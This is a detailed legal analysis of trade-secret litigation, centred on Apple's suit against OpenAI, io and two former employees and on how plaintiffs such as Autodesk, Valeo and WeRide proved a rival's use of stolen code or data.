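Apple brought four claims under the DTSA, one each against Liu, Tan and io, and one against the two OpenAI entities together. It also sued Liu and Tan for breach of contract. It brought no claim under CUTSA, although every defendant lives or has its headquarters in California.

The federal claims let Apple sue another company based in California in federal court, and the court could also hear the contract claims because they arise from the same events. The DTSA also covers misappropriation abroad if the wrongdoer is a US company or did something in the United States to further it. This helps Apple, which accuses OpenAI of trying to get secrets from Apple's overseas suppliers.

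Neither advantage explains why Apple left CUTSA out, since it could have sued under both statutes, as Valeo did. James Gale, a lawyer quoted in Cozen O'Connor's *Apple v OpenAI* (2026), thought the omission was strategic and suggested that Apple wanted to avoid pleading its secrets with particularity. Gale was inferring the motive, but Apple's later conduct fits his theory. When OpenAI objected that Apple had not identified its secrets, Apple cited *Quintara*, the 2025 ruling that plaintiffs under the DTSA need not identify them at the start of discovery.

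The choice left Apple with more to prove after July 14, four days after it sued, when *Comet* required DTSA plaintiffs to prove that their secrets were not readily ascertainable. Anyone may buy an Apple product and take it apart, so that burden could be heavy for any secret that a finished device reveals. It matters less for unreleased products and for methods used inside a factory.

CUTSA also displaces other California civil claims based on misappropriation of a trade secret, under section 3426.7 of the Civil Code. In *K.C. Multimedia v. Bank of America* (2009), a California appeal court held that this rule covers any claim that rests on the same core of facts as the trade secret claim, whatever the plaintiff calls it. Claims for unfair competition, breach of confidence or interference with a contract therefore often fail in these suits. A plaintiff probably can't save them by leaving CUTSA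 out of its complaint, because the statute itself displaces them.

Section 3426.7 expressly exempts contract claims, and a state statute cannot displace a federal one, so this objection does not apply to any of Apple's six claims. Apple's lawyers may have designed the complaint to avoid it, though that too is an inference.

### What the contract claims add

Apple requires its employees to sign an Intellectual Property Agreement. In it, Liu and Tan promised not to use or disclose Apple's "Proprietary Information" during or after their employment, and not to take documents containing it. To win a contract claim, Apple has to prove that the agreement was valid, that Apple met its own obligations, that the employee broke the agreement, and that Apple suffered damage. It does not have to prove that the information had economic value because it was secret, or that competitors could not readily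 find it.

This gives Apple a fallback, because Apple argues that any item that doesn't meet the definition of a trade secret is still confidential information under the agreement. Suppose Liu copied a test report whose contents a competitor could easily have worked out. The report might not be a trade secret under the DTSA, but he would still have broken his promise not to take Apple documents.

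Apple repeats the same fallback in its claims against OpenAI and io, where it helps Apple much less. Neither company signed the agreement, and Apple sued neither for breach of contract. If Apple accused them of inducing Liu and Tan to break their promises, CUTSA would probably displace the claim. So if Apple's information turns out not to be secret, the companies could escape liability while the two employees remained liable.

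California's ban on non-competes also limits what a confidentiality agreement can cover. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeal court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept the employee from working in his field at all. Apple has a strong claim to the contents of downloaded files. Its claim would be weaker if it read "Proprietary Information" to include everything an experienced hardware designer knows.

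Liu's employment contract sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, but Apple says the arbitration clause has an exception for preliminary injunctions. Apple therefore asks only for preliminary orders against Liu, while also seeking damages and a permanent injunction against Tan. Apple says in a footnote that it sued Liu so that it could ask for preliminary orders against all the defendants together. It would presumably have to seek damages from Liu in arbitration.

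Waymo faced the same problem with Levandowski and left him out of its suit. Uber then tried to send Waymo's claims to arbitration under Levandowski's agreements. Judge Alsup refused, and a federal appeals court upheld his decision in September 2017. Uber had never signed those agreements, and Waymo's claims against Uber did not rely on them. Apple's federal claims against OpenAI also rest on a statute rather than on Liu's contract, so OpenAI would have trouble moving them to arbitration.

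### Downloads after Liu's departure

Liu left Apple on January 22, 2026. According to Apple, he kept a work laptop, ignored requests to schedule an exit interview and later used the Apple computer of Yu-Ting Peng, a friend who still worked there. On about February 9 he discovered that a bug in Apple's login system still let him into its network storage. He wrote "LOL" to Peng and called it "so funny". Over several weeks he allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a set of technical documents more than a thousand pages long. One presentation described how Apple makes and tests its main circuit boards, which equipment it uses and what faults each machine can detect.

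Apple also alleges that Liu told Peng how to copy files without attracting the security team's attention and which confidential material to study before her own interview at OpenAI. Peng joined OpenAI in April, and Apple did not sue her.

Unlike the engineers in xAI's case, Liu was already working at OpenAI and designing its hardware when he allegedly downloaded the files. If OpenAI is responsible for how he acquired them, and he did so by improper means, Apple does not have to show that he used them.

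That depends on whether he acted within the scope of his job. The circuit board presentation would have been useful in his new work, and helping a recruit prepare for an interview would have helped OpenAI slightly. But Apple does not allege that anyone at OpenAI asked him to download the files, or that their contents have appeared in an OpenAI design. OpenAI could argue that looking through a former employer's storage was not part of his work as an engineer.

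### Parts, prototypes and "show and tell"

Apple's allegations about job interviews involve OpenAI's management more directly. Tan allegedly asked candidates about unreleased Apple products by their internal code names, and in one case asked, "What's the plan[?]" He allegedly told a candidate who still worked at Apple to bring parts she had worked on, such as batteries, circuit boards and shields, for a "show and tell". Another candidate was surprised to learn that people had taken such parts from the office.

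OpenAI also allegedly asked candidates to give a "Technical Deep Dive" presentation with slides and to explain how they had chosen components and vendors. Its instructions mentioned design files and prototypes. Hours before an interview with Tan, one Apple employee took screenshots and downloaded files about a secret project. Tan then asked about that project.

Asking for prototypes goes further than asking about past work, which Judge Lin considered routine in xAI's case, because a prototype normally belongs to the employer and may reveal an unreleased design. The request also answers her objection that OpenAI had merely received information. After 24 years at Apple, Tan could be expected to recognize its secrets, and courts generally treat what a senior executive learns on the job as known to the company.

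Apple's complaint is weakest on what the candidates revealed. A battery from an iPhone already on sale is not secret, since anyone can open the phone and examine it, and Apple does not say which of the requested parts came from unreleased products. It also does not describe what Tan learned in any interview. Its best evidence that the questions drew out confidential information is the candidate who downloaded files just before meeting him.

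### Coaching on exits

Tan allegedly had an internal Apple document, marked "Need to Know", on what managers should do when someone leaves. Apple says he and colleagues at OpenAI shared the document with recruits who had not yet given notice, so the recruits knew in advance what Apple's security staff would check. OpenAI also allegedly told recruits not to reveal their next employer, so that they could avoid the "dreaded walk out" and keep their access to Apple's systems for another two weeks. It allegedly warned them not to sign anything at the exit interview.

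None of this passed hardware secrets to OpenAI. Apple can use it as evidence of knowledge, since a company that helps recruits avoid security checks may have reason to expect that they are taking confidential information. There are also innocent explanations. People want to be paid for their notice period, and a departing employee can usually refuse new paperwork. Apple's allegation is still stronger than xAI's complaint about the finance executive who would not sign a certificate, because it involves advice from the new employer.

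Apple makes a related claim that resembles xAI's weakest one. Apple says departing employees emailed confidential files to their personal accounts "at OpenAI's instruction or for its benefit". An instruction from OpenAI would be inducement, but Apple does not identify one, and an employee can act for OpenAI's benefit without OpenAI knowing.

### Approaches to suppliers

Apple works with an outside firm on metal finishing processes, and the firm has agreed not to do that work for anyone else. Apple alleges that OpenAI, by itself or through io, had this firm carry out one of Apple's secret finishing processes by misleading it into thinking Apple had given permission. Apple says OpenAI also asked a second supplier detailed questions about batteries and power components that only insiders would know to ask.

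The metal-finishing allegation is the most damaging in the complaint, if Apple can prove it. It concerns a specific process, accuses OpenAI itself of using that process, and alleges misrepresentation, which is an improper means under the DTSA. Apple does not have to connect a recruit's files to an OpenAI product, because the supplier allegedly produced finished pieces for OpenAI. xAI made no comparable allegation. But Apple does not say who misled the supplier, when, or in what words, and OpenAI might reply that it asked for a common finish without knowing that Apple claimed the process.

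### "Institutional knowledge"

Apple accuses every defendant of "deploying Apple's institutional knowledge" in developing hardware for OpenAI. This is the broadest accusation in the complaint, and the hardest to reconcile with the rule that general skill belongs to the worker. Tan could not design a phone or a speaker without using skills he developed over 24 years at Apple, and under the reasoning in *SI Handling* those skills belong to him.

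Apple divides the trade secrets it claims into five categories: hardware design, manufacturing, components, testing and the supply chain. Some are specific, such as custom metal alloys, but others come close to describing general competence. For example, Apple claims that knowing how its suppliers, factories and design teams fit together is "a trade secret in its own right". It also claims negative know-how, meaning knowledge of approaches it tested and rejected.

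In *SI Handling*, the names of suppliers did not qualify as secrets because the suppliers could tell anyone about the relationship. Apple says that its suppliers sign strict confidentiality agreements, but some of these relationships are public. For example, Apple describes Foxconn as its iPhone assembler in the complaint.

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), made a similar distinction. He said that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is not illegal in California, but that it would be a problem for OpenAI if they took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them. Apple accepts that its former employees will know confidential information and says it objects only to their using it. The phrase "institutional knowledge" adds nothing to Apple's other allegations if it means the contents of particular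 files and processes, but if it means more, Apple is asking for something close to a non-compete. Waymo damaged a stronger case by claiming general engineering principles, and Apple would probably do better to drop the phrase before trial.

### OpenAI's motion to dismiss

On August 5, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that Apple had not shown that it owned a protectable secret and had not plausibly alleged misappropriation or injury, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple hits back at OpenAI’s bid to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI said that Tan had asked for parts that anyone could buy, and that he had kept the exit document to help new hires follow Apple's procedures. Its lawyers argued that his interviews followed normal industry practice, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple’s Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026).

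Apple replied that nobody needs a "show and tell" for products already on sale. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because an engineer can learn a lot from hearing a designer explain a part that anyone can buy. Whether the explanation reveals a secret depends on what the designer says.

The two sides also disagreed about what a judge may consider at this stage. MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reported that OpenAI had attached text messages, its interview guide and a website that lists Apple's code names. Apple objected that a motion to dismiss tests only the complaint. OpenAI had also said that an innocent explanation of Tan's conduct was "at least equally plausible". Apple replied that a case goes forward under Ninth Circuit precedent when both sides' explanations are plausible, but Judge Lin had been stricter with xAI.

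Apple's answer about identifying its secrets was less convincing. Apple said that describing them in a public filing would destroy their secrecy, but it could have asked to file the descriptions under seal.

In a reply brief of August 26, OpenAI asked Judge Edward Davila to dismiss the case with prejudice, meaning without a chance to amend, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Prejudice* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the motion on November 27 without giving a reason, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over alleged trade secret theft*. It may have expected to lose, or may have found it awkward to call Apple's claims too vague on the day it filed similar claims of its own. Because of the withdrawal, Davila, who had dismissed Apple's trade secret claim against Rivos in 2023, never had to decide whether the new complaint was stronger.

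Apple requested a preliminary injunction. In October, after Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an order, OpenAI pledged not to use the information Apple claims as its trade secrets.

### Liu's messages with Apple staff

OpenAI published its account on August 3 in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), which includes messages from Apple employees asking Liu for help after his last day. One colleague spent several days copying files from Liu's personal iCloud account with his permission. That colleague later asked him about shipping plans, a component and a power supply, and Liu answered. In March a different Apple employee called the conversation "highly irregular" and asked to leave it.

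These messages help OpenAI somewhat. They suggest Liu's old team treated him as a source of information long after he left, and that not everyone there followed the strict secrecy Apple describes. They could also explain why Liu looked at some Apple files in February and March.

The published messages do not explain the conduct that Apple sued over. Apple said in its reply, quoted by 9to5Mac, that a manager's question did not give Liu permission to "raid" its storage. Nobody in the messages asks him to download dozens of files. The closest is a March message in which Liu tells his former colleagues which team folder to look in, which he could have done from memory. The messages also don't address the advice he allegedly gave Peng.

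### The misdirected email

Apple alleged that it wrote to OpenAI in February with its concerns and that OpenAI never responded. Such a letter could have put OpenAI on notice. OpenAI answered that Apple's outside lawyers confused two Asian surnames and emailed the wrong person.

The emails OpenAI published are less clear than either company's account. On February 23 Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, emailed OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, about former Apple employees who had kept confidential information. Thirteen minutes later he emailed Chang again to thank him for a phone call the two had never had. Chang complained to Apple's in-house lawyers. Gross explained the next day that he had meant the second email for a former Apple employee named Wang, who had called and offered to cooperate "in resolving any issues".

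By Gross's account, then, only the second email went to the wrong person, and OpenAI's general counsel received the first. OpenAI also says Apple said it was "resolving any issues", but in the email those words describe Wang's offer. Chang did respond, though only to complain. OpenAI says that Apple never mentioned the specific accusations in the lawsuit and then sent nothing more for five months. On that evidence, the February letter would have warned OpenAI that some recruits might have kept files, but hardly about Liu's downloads or Tan's interviews.

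### Apple's file permissions and iCloud

OpenAI also blames Apple's practices, saying that Apple often fails to cut off former employees' access, so they can still open Apple files unintentionally or even unknowingly. It argues that Apple encouraged staff to use personal iCloud accounts for work and monitored their personal messages on company devices, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI tells the court Apple’s trade-secret case is “a mess of Apple’s own making”*. In an August 31 filing, OpenAI accused Apple of blaming others for its own "sloppy procedures", according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here*.

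The argument has two legal uses. If Apple left its files accessible to former employees, it may not have taken reasonable measures to keep them secret, and then they were never trade secrets. If work files went to personal accounts automatically, an employee who still has some may have done nothing wrong. The second use seems stronger because it could explain many cases in which former employees merely kept Apple files, and it weakens any inference that OpenAI told them to.

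It helps Liu much less, because he allegedly noticed that he still had access and then used it for weeks. The law requires only reasonable measures, and Apple cites network permissions, encryption, exit procedures and confidentiality agreements. Apple calls the bug rare and says its server logs show that the few other people affected took nothing. OpenAI calls lingering access a common problem. Discovery of Apple's access records should settle who is right.

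### OpenAI's counterclaims

On October 14 OpenAI told the court that a former employee had taken confidential files to Apple, and it asked for time to investigate, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. The man had left Apple for OpenAI, stayed six months and returned to Apple in June 2026. OpenAI said he had sent more than 100 files about unreleased hardware to personal accounts. Apple answered that it had found no confidential OpenAI information and had asked for more details to keep looking, according to press reports collected in Tsai's *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (2026).

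OpenAI filed its counterclaims on November 27. It now alleges that an engineer who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI sent "dozens" of documents about a prototype to his personal phone numbers, and that in July he presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple staff "at Apple's request". Hines quotes OpenAI's suggestion that he may have joined the company to steal the documents. OpenAI's only support for this is the timing, and he may have gone back to Apple because he disliked the new job.

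The alleged presentation matters most because it concerns Apple's own conduct. If senior staff asked a returning employee to describe a rival's unreleased product, they could hardly claim to have received the information passively. But Apple can borrow from OpenAI's defense against xAI and say that managers often ask new hires about their last job. OpenAI, which criticized Apple for letting work material reach personal accounts, must also show that it took reasonable measures to protect its own files.

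The counterclaims go beyond trade secrets. OpenAI says that Apple pressured shared suppliers not to work with it, and that one supplier moved OpenAI's production to a night shift. It also challenges a contract term that bars former Apple employees from recruiting their old colleagues for a year. OpenAI repeats its criticism of the iCloud practice, which it says lets Apple accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft (CBS News, *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*, 2026).

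OpenAI has a good chance of winning on that last point. In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya* (2018), a California appeals court refused to enforce a similar term under the state's ban on non-competes, and Judge Davila followed that decision in *WeRide v. Kun Huang*. But winning on that point would not defeat Apple's trade secret claims, because employees who are free to recruit former colleagues still may not ask them for secrets.

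Apple denies the counterclaims and says its case is about deliberate theft, not files that people kept by accident. By early December 2026 the court had not ruled on the merits of either side's claims.

### iyO's claims against io and Tan

In March 2026 iyO, a small company that makes a computer worn in the ear, also brought trade secret claims against Tan, along with OpenAI and io. It had already sued io and OpenAI in 2025 over the name "io", which sounds like its own, and had separately sued a former executive for allegedly disclosing to Tan a confidential drawing of an unreleased product. As in Apple's suit, much depends on what Tan received and whether he recognized it as secret. A single drawing is easier to identify and compare with a finished device than Apple's five broad categories, but iyO has no equivalent of the messages on Apple's laptops. The US District Court for the Northern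 District of California granted iyO a preliminary injunction in April (*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2026), but the order concerned the trademark dispute, so it does not support either company's trade secret claims.

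## How a plaintiff proves that the information was used

An engineer who copies files usually leaves a record on the old employer's systems. If the engineer then uses the files, the traces are at the new company, where the old employer can't look. That is one reason xAI could describe downloads in detail but had no facts about any use of the files at OpenAI.

Direct proof of use is rare, so courts let a plaintiff rely on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which a jury can infer use. Use also covers more than copying. In her ruling on Valeo's suit against Nvidia, Judge Wise relied on decisions that count a secret as used if a company starts from it or uses it to avoid pitfalls. A company that adds its own improvements is still liable if the result is "substantially derived" from the secret.

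### What a trained model hides

An expert can compare two ordinary programs directly, but a trained model offers much less to compare. Nobody can search its weights for the data mixture or the training schedule. Two runs of the same training recipe from different random starting points produce different weights, so a difference in weights doesn't rule out a shared recipe. Similar test scores don't prove one either, because different recipes can produce equally good models.

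Copied weights are easy to recognize, since two separately trained models would not match number for number. Models sometimes repeat distinctive passages from their training data, so a company could plant invented sentences in its private data sets and later check whether a rival's model completes them. A match would be good evidence that the rival had trained on the data, but it would not show whether the rival had also used the company's data proportions or training settings, which an engineer can carry away in memory.

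The documents that record a training recipe are configuration files, lists of training data, logs of trial runs and engineers' messages about the results. The defendant holds all of them, so the plaintiff needs some outward sign of use before obtaining them through discovery.

### Copied code and shared bugs

The best sign is a mistake that appears in both products. In March 2014, Autodesk, which makes the technical drawing program AutoCAD, sued a Chinese competitor, ZWSoft, in federal court in California. ZWSoft had supposedly built a new version of its own program, ZWCAD+, "from the ground up". But according to Autodesk's account in Schnitger Corp's *Autodesk and ZWSoft settle IP suit* (2015), ZWCAD+ contained old bugs in tools such as hatching and trimming that Autodesk had since fixed in AutoCAD. Autodesk alleged that one bug, which appeared when a user tried to shade certain shapes,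 was also in AutoCAD 2007 and 2008 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Autodesk, Inc. v. ZWCAD Software Co., Ltd. et al*, 2015, an order refusing to dismiss the suit).

Two teams working on the same problem may write similar code because the problem calls for it, but that gives them no reason to make the same error. In its complaint, which Digital Engineering 24/7 quotes, the plaintiff also pointed to "programming remnants" and argued that coincidence could not explain the duplication.

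About a year into the case, a man named Zou told Autodesk that he had been a project manager for ZWCAD+ and could help prove the copying, but worried that ZWSoft would sue him for theft of trade secrets if he did, according to a second order in *Autodesk, Inc. v. ZWCAD Software Co., Ltd. et al* (2015). A witness from inside the defendant company can be as valuable as a shared bug, but trade secret law, which Autodesk itself was relying on, may discourage such witnesses from coming forward.

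ZWSoft at first denied the allegations, then discovered that an employee had improperly used AutoCAD's intellectual property while developing ZWCAD+. When the companies settled, Autodesk announced that ZWSoft's chief executive had publicly acknowledged the error and agreed to withdraw the program from every market. No jury had to evaluate the bugs as evidence, but ZWSoft's admission suggests that Autodesk had drawn the right conclusion from them.

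Shared bugs prove less if the two programs have a common source. AI companies build on many of the same open-source libraries and inherit their faults. Two teams that use the same AI coding assistant might also end up with the same odd mistake. An expert has to rule out these explanations before a shared bug is strong evidence of copying. The absence of shared bugs is also becoming weaker evidence that nothing was copied, because an engineer can ask an AI tool to rewrite stolen code so that hardly a line matches.

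### A direct sighting

Valeo's evidence was different because its own employees allegedly saw the stolen code. During a video call in 2022, Mohammad Moniruzzaman, the engineer who had moved to Nvidia, shared his screen by mistake and showed his former colleagues source code they recognized at once, according to Valeo's complaint as reported by Fortune (2023). The material was labeled "ValeoDocs", and a screenshot of it led to the criminal and civil cases, DigiTimes reported.

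The sighting was strong evidence that an Nvidia engineer still had Valeo's code, but it did not prove that any of the code had gone into Nvidia's product. Valeo struggled to prove this in Germany, where it sued Nvidia twice. In the first case, the court found that Valeo had not shown that Nvidia possessed its secrets. In the second, Valeo withdrew its allegations after a neutral, court-appointed expert reported findings.

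In California, Valeo added circumstantial evidence, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized in its August 2025 order:

- German police had found Valeo documents and hardware pinned to the walls of Moniruzzaman's workspace, and an inspection of his laptop found Valeo source code.
- Nvidia's removal of his contributions left older versions of the code open to its engineers, according to Valeo. Valeo also said that Arthur Rajala, who ran the removal, had learned about Valeo's code from Moniruzzaman himself.
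- Nvidia's parking software had "disaster" failures in March 2023 and performed much better by June.
- Several functions in Nvidia's code resembled Valeo's.

Judge Wise held that a jury could infer use from these facts together. Of the seven claimed secrets that Nvidia challenged individually, she let four go to trial and threw out three. For one of those three, Valeo had relied on its expert's reading of two emails that it never gave the court.

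The improvement in 2023 seems the weakest item on Valeo's list. Nvidia had cut off Moniruzzaman's access in May 2022, ten months before the failures, so his files can explain the later progress only if his colleagues went back to his work or remembered what he had told them. Nvidia maintained that it developed its technology independently. Daily Journal's *Valeo, Nvidia delay trial to pursue settlement talks* (2025) reported that the judge postponed the trial while the companies negotiated. They settled on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether Nvidia had used the code.

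### *WeRide v. Kun Huang*: ten weeks and a radar

WeRide relied on how quickly a competitor had built a self-driving car, and on what the car looked like, to infer that the competitor had used its information. It had no evidence that the two companies' code shared a bug, or that anyone had seen its code in the competitor's hands.

WeRide, which developed self-driving cars for the Chinese market, removed its chief executive, Jing Wang, in January 2018. WeRide alleged that Wang then founded a competitor, AllRide, and recruited Kun Huang, who was in charge of WeRide's hardware. WeRide sued Wang, Huang, AllRide and an affiliated company that November. Judge Davila reviewed the evidence when he granted a preliminary injunction in *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* on March 22, 2019.

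Huang began downloading more of WeRide's data around the time he started to consider other jobs. On August 7, 2018, six days before he left, he copied 1,192 files from a shared work laptop to a USB device. The same day, he deleted files from that laptop and erased the other one WeRide had issued to him. Someone opened several hundred of the copied files after his last day, though Huang said he did not recall opening the ones WeRide had identified.

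WeRide claimed ten trade secrets, all source code for mapping, locating a car, and choosing its next maneuver. It had analyzed the USB device and found none of them. Davila still found that WeRide was likely to win against Huang. He relied on the downloads, the copying and the deletions, and noted that Huang never denied in his sworn statements that he had taken or used the claimed secrets.

#### The speed of AllRide's progress

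To make its case against AllRide, WeRide had to connect the code to AllRide's car. On October 22, 2018, ten weeks after Huang's last day, AllRide showed a video at a recruiting event in Nanjing. The video, just under three minutes long, showed a car with nobody in the driver's seat stopping for pedestrians and changing lanes to pass a slower vehicle. WeRide's expert, Matthew Walter, said that no company could have developed this technology independently in ten weeks, even if Huang had joined a fully equipped research staff. Many engineers had worked on WeRide's own code for 18 months, at a cost of more than $45 million, according to the fuller text of the order at the Caselaw Access Project.

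AllRide answered that it might have started 19 weeks before the event. Davila was not persuaded, because AllRide presumably knew when it had started and offered no evidence of the date. Huang said he had joined an existing team but didn't say how many engineers it had or how long they had been working. AllRide also noted that WeRide had tested driverless cars within five or six weeks of its own founding. WeRide replied with evidence that those early tests were much simpler than what AllRide's video showed.

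#### The position of the radar

AllRide mounted its radar at the front center of the roof, as WeRide did. Walter said that most designs put it on the front bumper or the rearview mirror, and that the roof position had no inherent advantage. However, WeRide's software interpreted the radar's signals correctly only if the radar was there. AllRide produced a picture of a Waymo car with radar on its roof, but that radar was farther back.

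A detail like this is persuasive when it is arbitrary. If the roof had been the best place for a radar, any competent engineer might have put it there. Chatbots have few outward features this revealing, so an AI company will seldom find such evidence without discovery.

#### The injunction

Davila concluded that WeRide was likely to win against AllRide as well. He relied on the ten weeks again, this time as evidence of AllRide's knowledge. He reasoned that its other engineers should have realized Huang had brought outside technology with him, since they could not have built the car so quickly themselves. He barred Huang and AllRide from using or disclosing WeRide's confidential information and from destroying related records, and he ordered them to allow inspection of their source code and devices. WeRide had to post a bond of only $25,000.

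Davila refused an injunction against Wang, who denied any role in AllRide's technical work. He extended the order to Wang after later evidence suggested that Wang controlled the company. Courthouse News reported that Davila also barred the defendants from creating new corporate entities, after WeRide accused them of using shell companies to avoid the first injunction.

### The speed inference at an AI laboratory

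Suppose that Lab A needed 300 trial runs to find the training recipe for its best model. One of its engineers moves to Lab B, which finishes a comparable model ten weeks later. The final training run takes six weeks however good the recipe is, which leaves Lab B four weeks to find one. Each batch of ten trials takes two days to run, and studying the results and preparing the next batch takes another two. Lab B therefore has time for only seven batches, or 70 trials, to find a recipe comparable to the one that took Lab A 300.

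This looks suspicious, but modest changes to the assumptions can remove most of the suspicion:

| Assumption | Trials needed | Trials Lab B had time for |
|---|---|---|
| As Lab A alleges | 300 | 70 |
| Lab B began nine weeks before the engineer arrived | 300 | 220 |
| New papers have ruled out two thirds of the options | 100 | 70 |
| The same papers, and AI tools do the engineers' two days of work almost at once | 100 | 140 |

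In the last row, Lab B had more time than it would have needed without any secret. A larger cluster of chips or good luck would have the same effect, and luck matters more in a search than in writing a million lines of code.

The inference depends on how unusual the speed is. Suppose jurors think, before they hear about the timing, that there is a 25 percent chance that Lab B used the recipe. Suppose also that a lab with the recipe would finish within ten weeks 80 percent of the time, and a lab without it only 2 percent of the time. The timing is then 40 times as likely if Lab B used the recipe, and the chance of use rises to about 93 percent. But if the field is moving so fast that 40 percent of labs would finish within ten weeks without the recipe, the timing is only twice as likely, and the chance of use rises to 40 percent. Lab A would lose in the second case, because a civil plaintiff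 has to show that use is more likely than not.

Lab A can improve its case by comparing Lab B's pace with that of similar laboratories, or with Lab B's own earlier pace. A sudden jump on the one project that the new engineer joined is stronger evidence than fast progress everywhere. Davila's reasoning would also help Lab A if Lab B refused to say when its project began. But the ten-week inference came from 2018, when engineers wrote their code by hand, and a court should hesitate to apply the same number of weeks to a company whose engineers work with AI tools.

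### Patents, logs and chatbot histories

A patent application can supply some of the evidence that a plaintiff would otherwise need discovery to get. It names the inventors and carries a filing date, and in the United States it normally becomes public after 18 months. If a recruit appears as an inventor a few months after changing jobs, and the application describes the old employer's unpublished method, the plaintiff has a document to compare with its own. The application may also disclose the secret. However, companies patent many ideas they never use, and AI companies have good reasons not to patent their training methods.

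Device and cloud logs are the most common evidence in these suits, but they are usually the least informative about use. They are more informative if they also cover the engineer's time at the new job. A log that shows the engineer opening an old data recipe on the morning before launching a training run comes close to proving use. In WeRide's case, Huang logged into an AllRide account on July 24, 2018, while he still worked at WeRide and a few hours after he opened its source code.

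Plaintiffs have started to use chatbot histories in the same way. In November 2026 Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, sued a former senior engineer in New York state court. Dorsia alleged that he had planned his move to a rival startup, Rumor, using a Claude account that Dorsia paid for. He allegedly ignored the chatbot's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information, according to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*.

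If the chat history is authentic, it could help prove the engineer's state of mind, because he could hardly say that the risk had never occurred to him. Plaintiffs have used search histories the same way for years. Huang, for example, searched for "what is employee solicit and consequence" just before he left WeRide. But a chatbot's warning doesn't make the information a trade secret, and a plan to take files doesn't show that Rumor received or used them. People also ask chatbots about things they then decide not to do.

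The new employer's chatbot accounts may be better evidence of use, because they can connect the taking to the product more directly than most other records. If an engineer pastes an old employer's document into an assistant at work and asks for code that does the same thing, the chat history would contain the secret, the request and the resulting code, all with dates.

### Independent development and other defenses

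A defendant can admit that its product resembles the plaintiff's and still win by showing that its own engineers developed it. A California appeals court held in *Sargent Fletcher v. Able* (2003) that the plaintiff keeps the burden of proving use when a defendant raises this defense, but the defendant must produce some evidence for it.

The best evidence of independent development is a dated engineering record from before the recruit arrived, such as a design document, a series of code changes or a log of trial runs. The dates should come from a system that the engineers can't easily edit. A record of false starts also helps, because a team that already had the answer would have had no reason to make them.

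Defendants also point to public sources, but these can easily prove too little. Huang cited articles describing the functions that WeRide's software performed, and Davila replied that WeRide claimed the code, not the functions. To show independent development, a company needs evidence of what its team actually did. AllRide later said that it had built on Autoware, open-source software for self-driving cars, and one of its experts testified that a version of Autoware could have performed the maneuvers in the video with minor changes. He did not say that AllRide's car had used that version, and he had not examined the code that AllRide handed over.

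A company can prepare for the argument that it used a secret by separating its teams. In a clean room, engineers who have never seen the secret write the product from public sources or from a specification that lawyers have checked, and anyone who might know the secret stays out. Valeo criticized Nvidia for removing Moniruzzaman's work without using a clean room. An AI laboratory could similarly keep a recruit off the project closest to his or her old job for some months. But the laboratory would lose the recruit's help on the project it probably hired him or her for, and no procedure records hints given in casual conversation.

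### Evidence that AllRide destroyed

AllRide had the chance to prove independent development but did not. After the injunction, it gave WeRide the code that had supposedly driven the car in the video. An AllRide engineer testified that the car measured the speed of the vehicle ahead and decided whether to pass. Walter examined the code and concluded that it could not make such decisions. AllRide said that the car had followed waypoints, which are coordinates fixed in advance, but that it had not kept the files.

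Internal emails from the autumn of 2018 could have settled whether AllRide used WeRide's information. But when AllRide set up its email that July, it replaced the usual setting with one that deleted every message after 90 days, which it said saved a few hundred dollars a month. It left the setting on after WeRide sued, and for almost three months after the injunction had forbidden it to destroy records. AllRide discovered the problem in June 2019 but did not tell the court until August, the night before a hearing about the deleted documents.

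Judge Davila's 2020 sanctions decision in *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes much more destruction. AllRide deleted six email accounts, including two of Wang's after the suit began. It also wiped the laptops of departing staff and adopted an app with disappearing messages, which Wang had recommended. Huang traded in a working personal laptop for an Apple gift card on the day WeRide sent Wang a warning letter. Two days after the injunction, he began altering source code files on his AllRide laptop.

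The most serious loss was a set of weekly reports. Huang had told AllRide's engineers to list the code files they worked on, so the reports would have shown what the team was building in the weeks before the video. AllRide couldn't produce any from before November 2018.

Davila found real doubts about whether the code AllRide had handed over was genuine, and found that nobody could resolve them without the emails. He considered telling jurors that they could assume the missing messages were unfavorable to the defendants, but decided that this would still leave WeRide without the evidence to prove its case. In April 2020 he struck out the defenses of AllRide, Wang and Huang, ordered the clerk to enter default against them, and made them pay WeRide's related legal costs. Courts disagree about which standard of proof applies to the question of destruction, and he applied the ordinary civil standard.

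WeRide asked for more than $2 million in costs, but the parties settled before Judge Davila set the amount, according to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Autonomous Vehicle Competitors Resolve Trade Secrets Case Colored by Staggering Spoliation* (2020). Davila then dismissed the case with prejudice, Courthouse News reported. WeRide had won on liability without proving at trial that AllRide used its code.

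The duty to keep evidence can begin well before a suit. Davila found that Huang's duty began on July 31, 2018, when WeRide decided to end his employment, four months before it sued. An AI laboratory that routinely deletes the logs of failed training runs to save storage would have to stop once it could reasonably expect a suit about them. If it didn't, it might lose its best defense, and the court might bar it from presenting any defense, as happened to AllRide.

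### What outside experts can and cannot establish

A code comparison can identify matching lines, file names, comments and bugs, and an expert can set aside matches that come from open-source software. The comparison can't show whether an engineer read the old code and then wrote something different with the same logic. It also depends on whether the defendant handed over the right code. AllRide's expert found that the code WeRide received matched the code in AllRide's repository, and that nobody had altered the record of changes. Judge Davila gave these findings little weight because that record came from the same code whose authenticity was in doubt.

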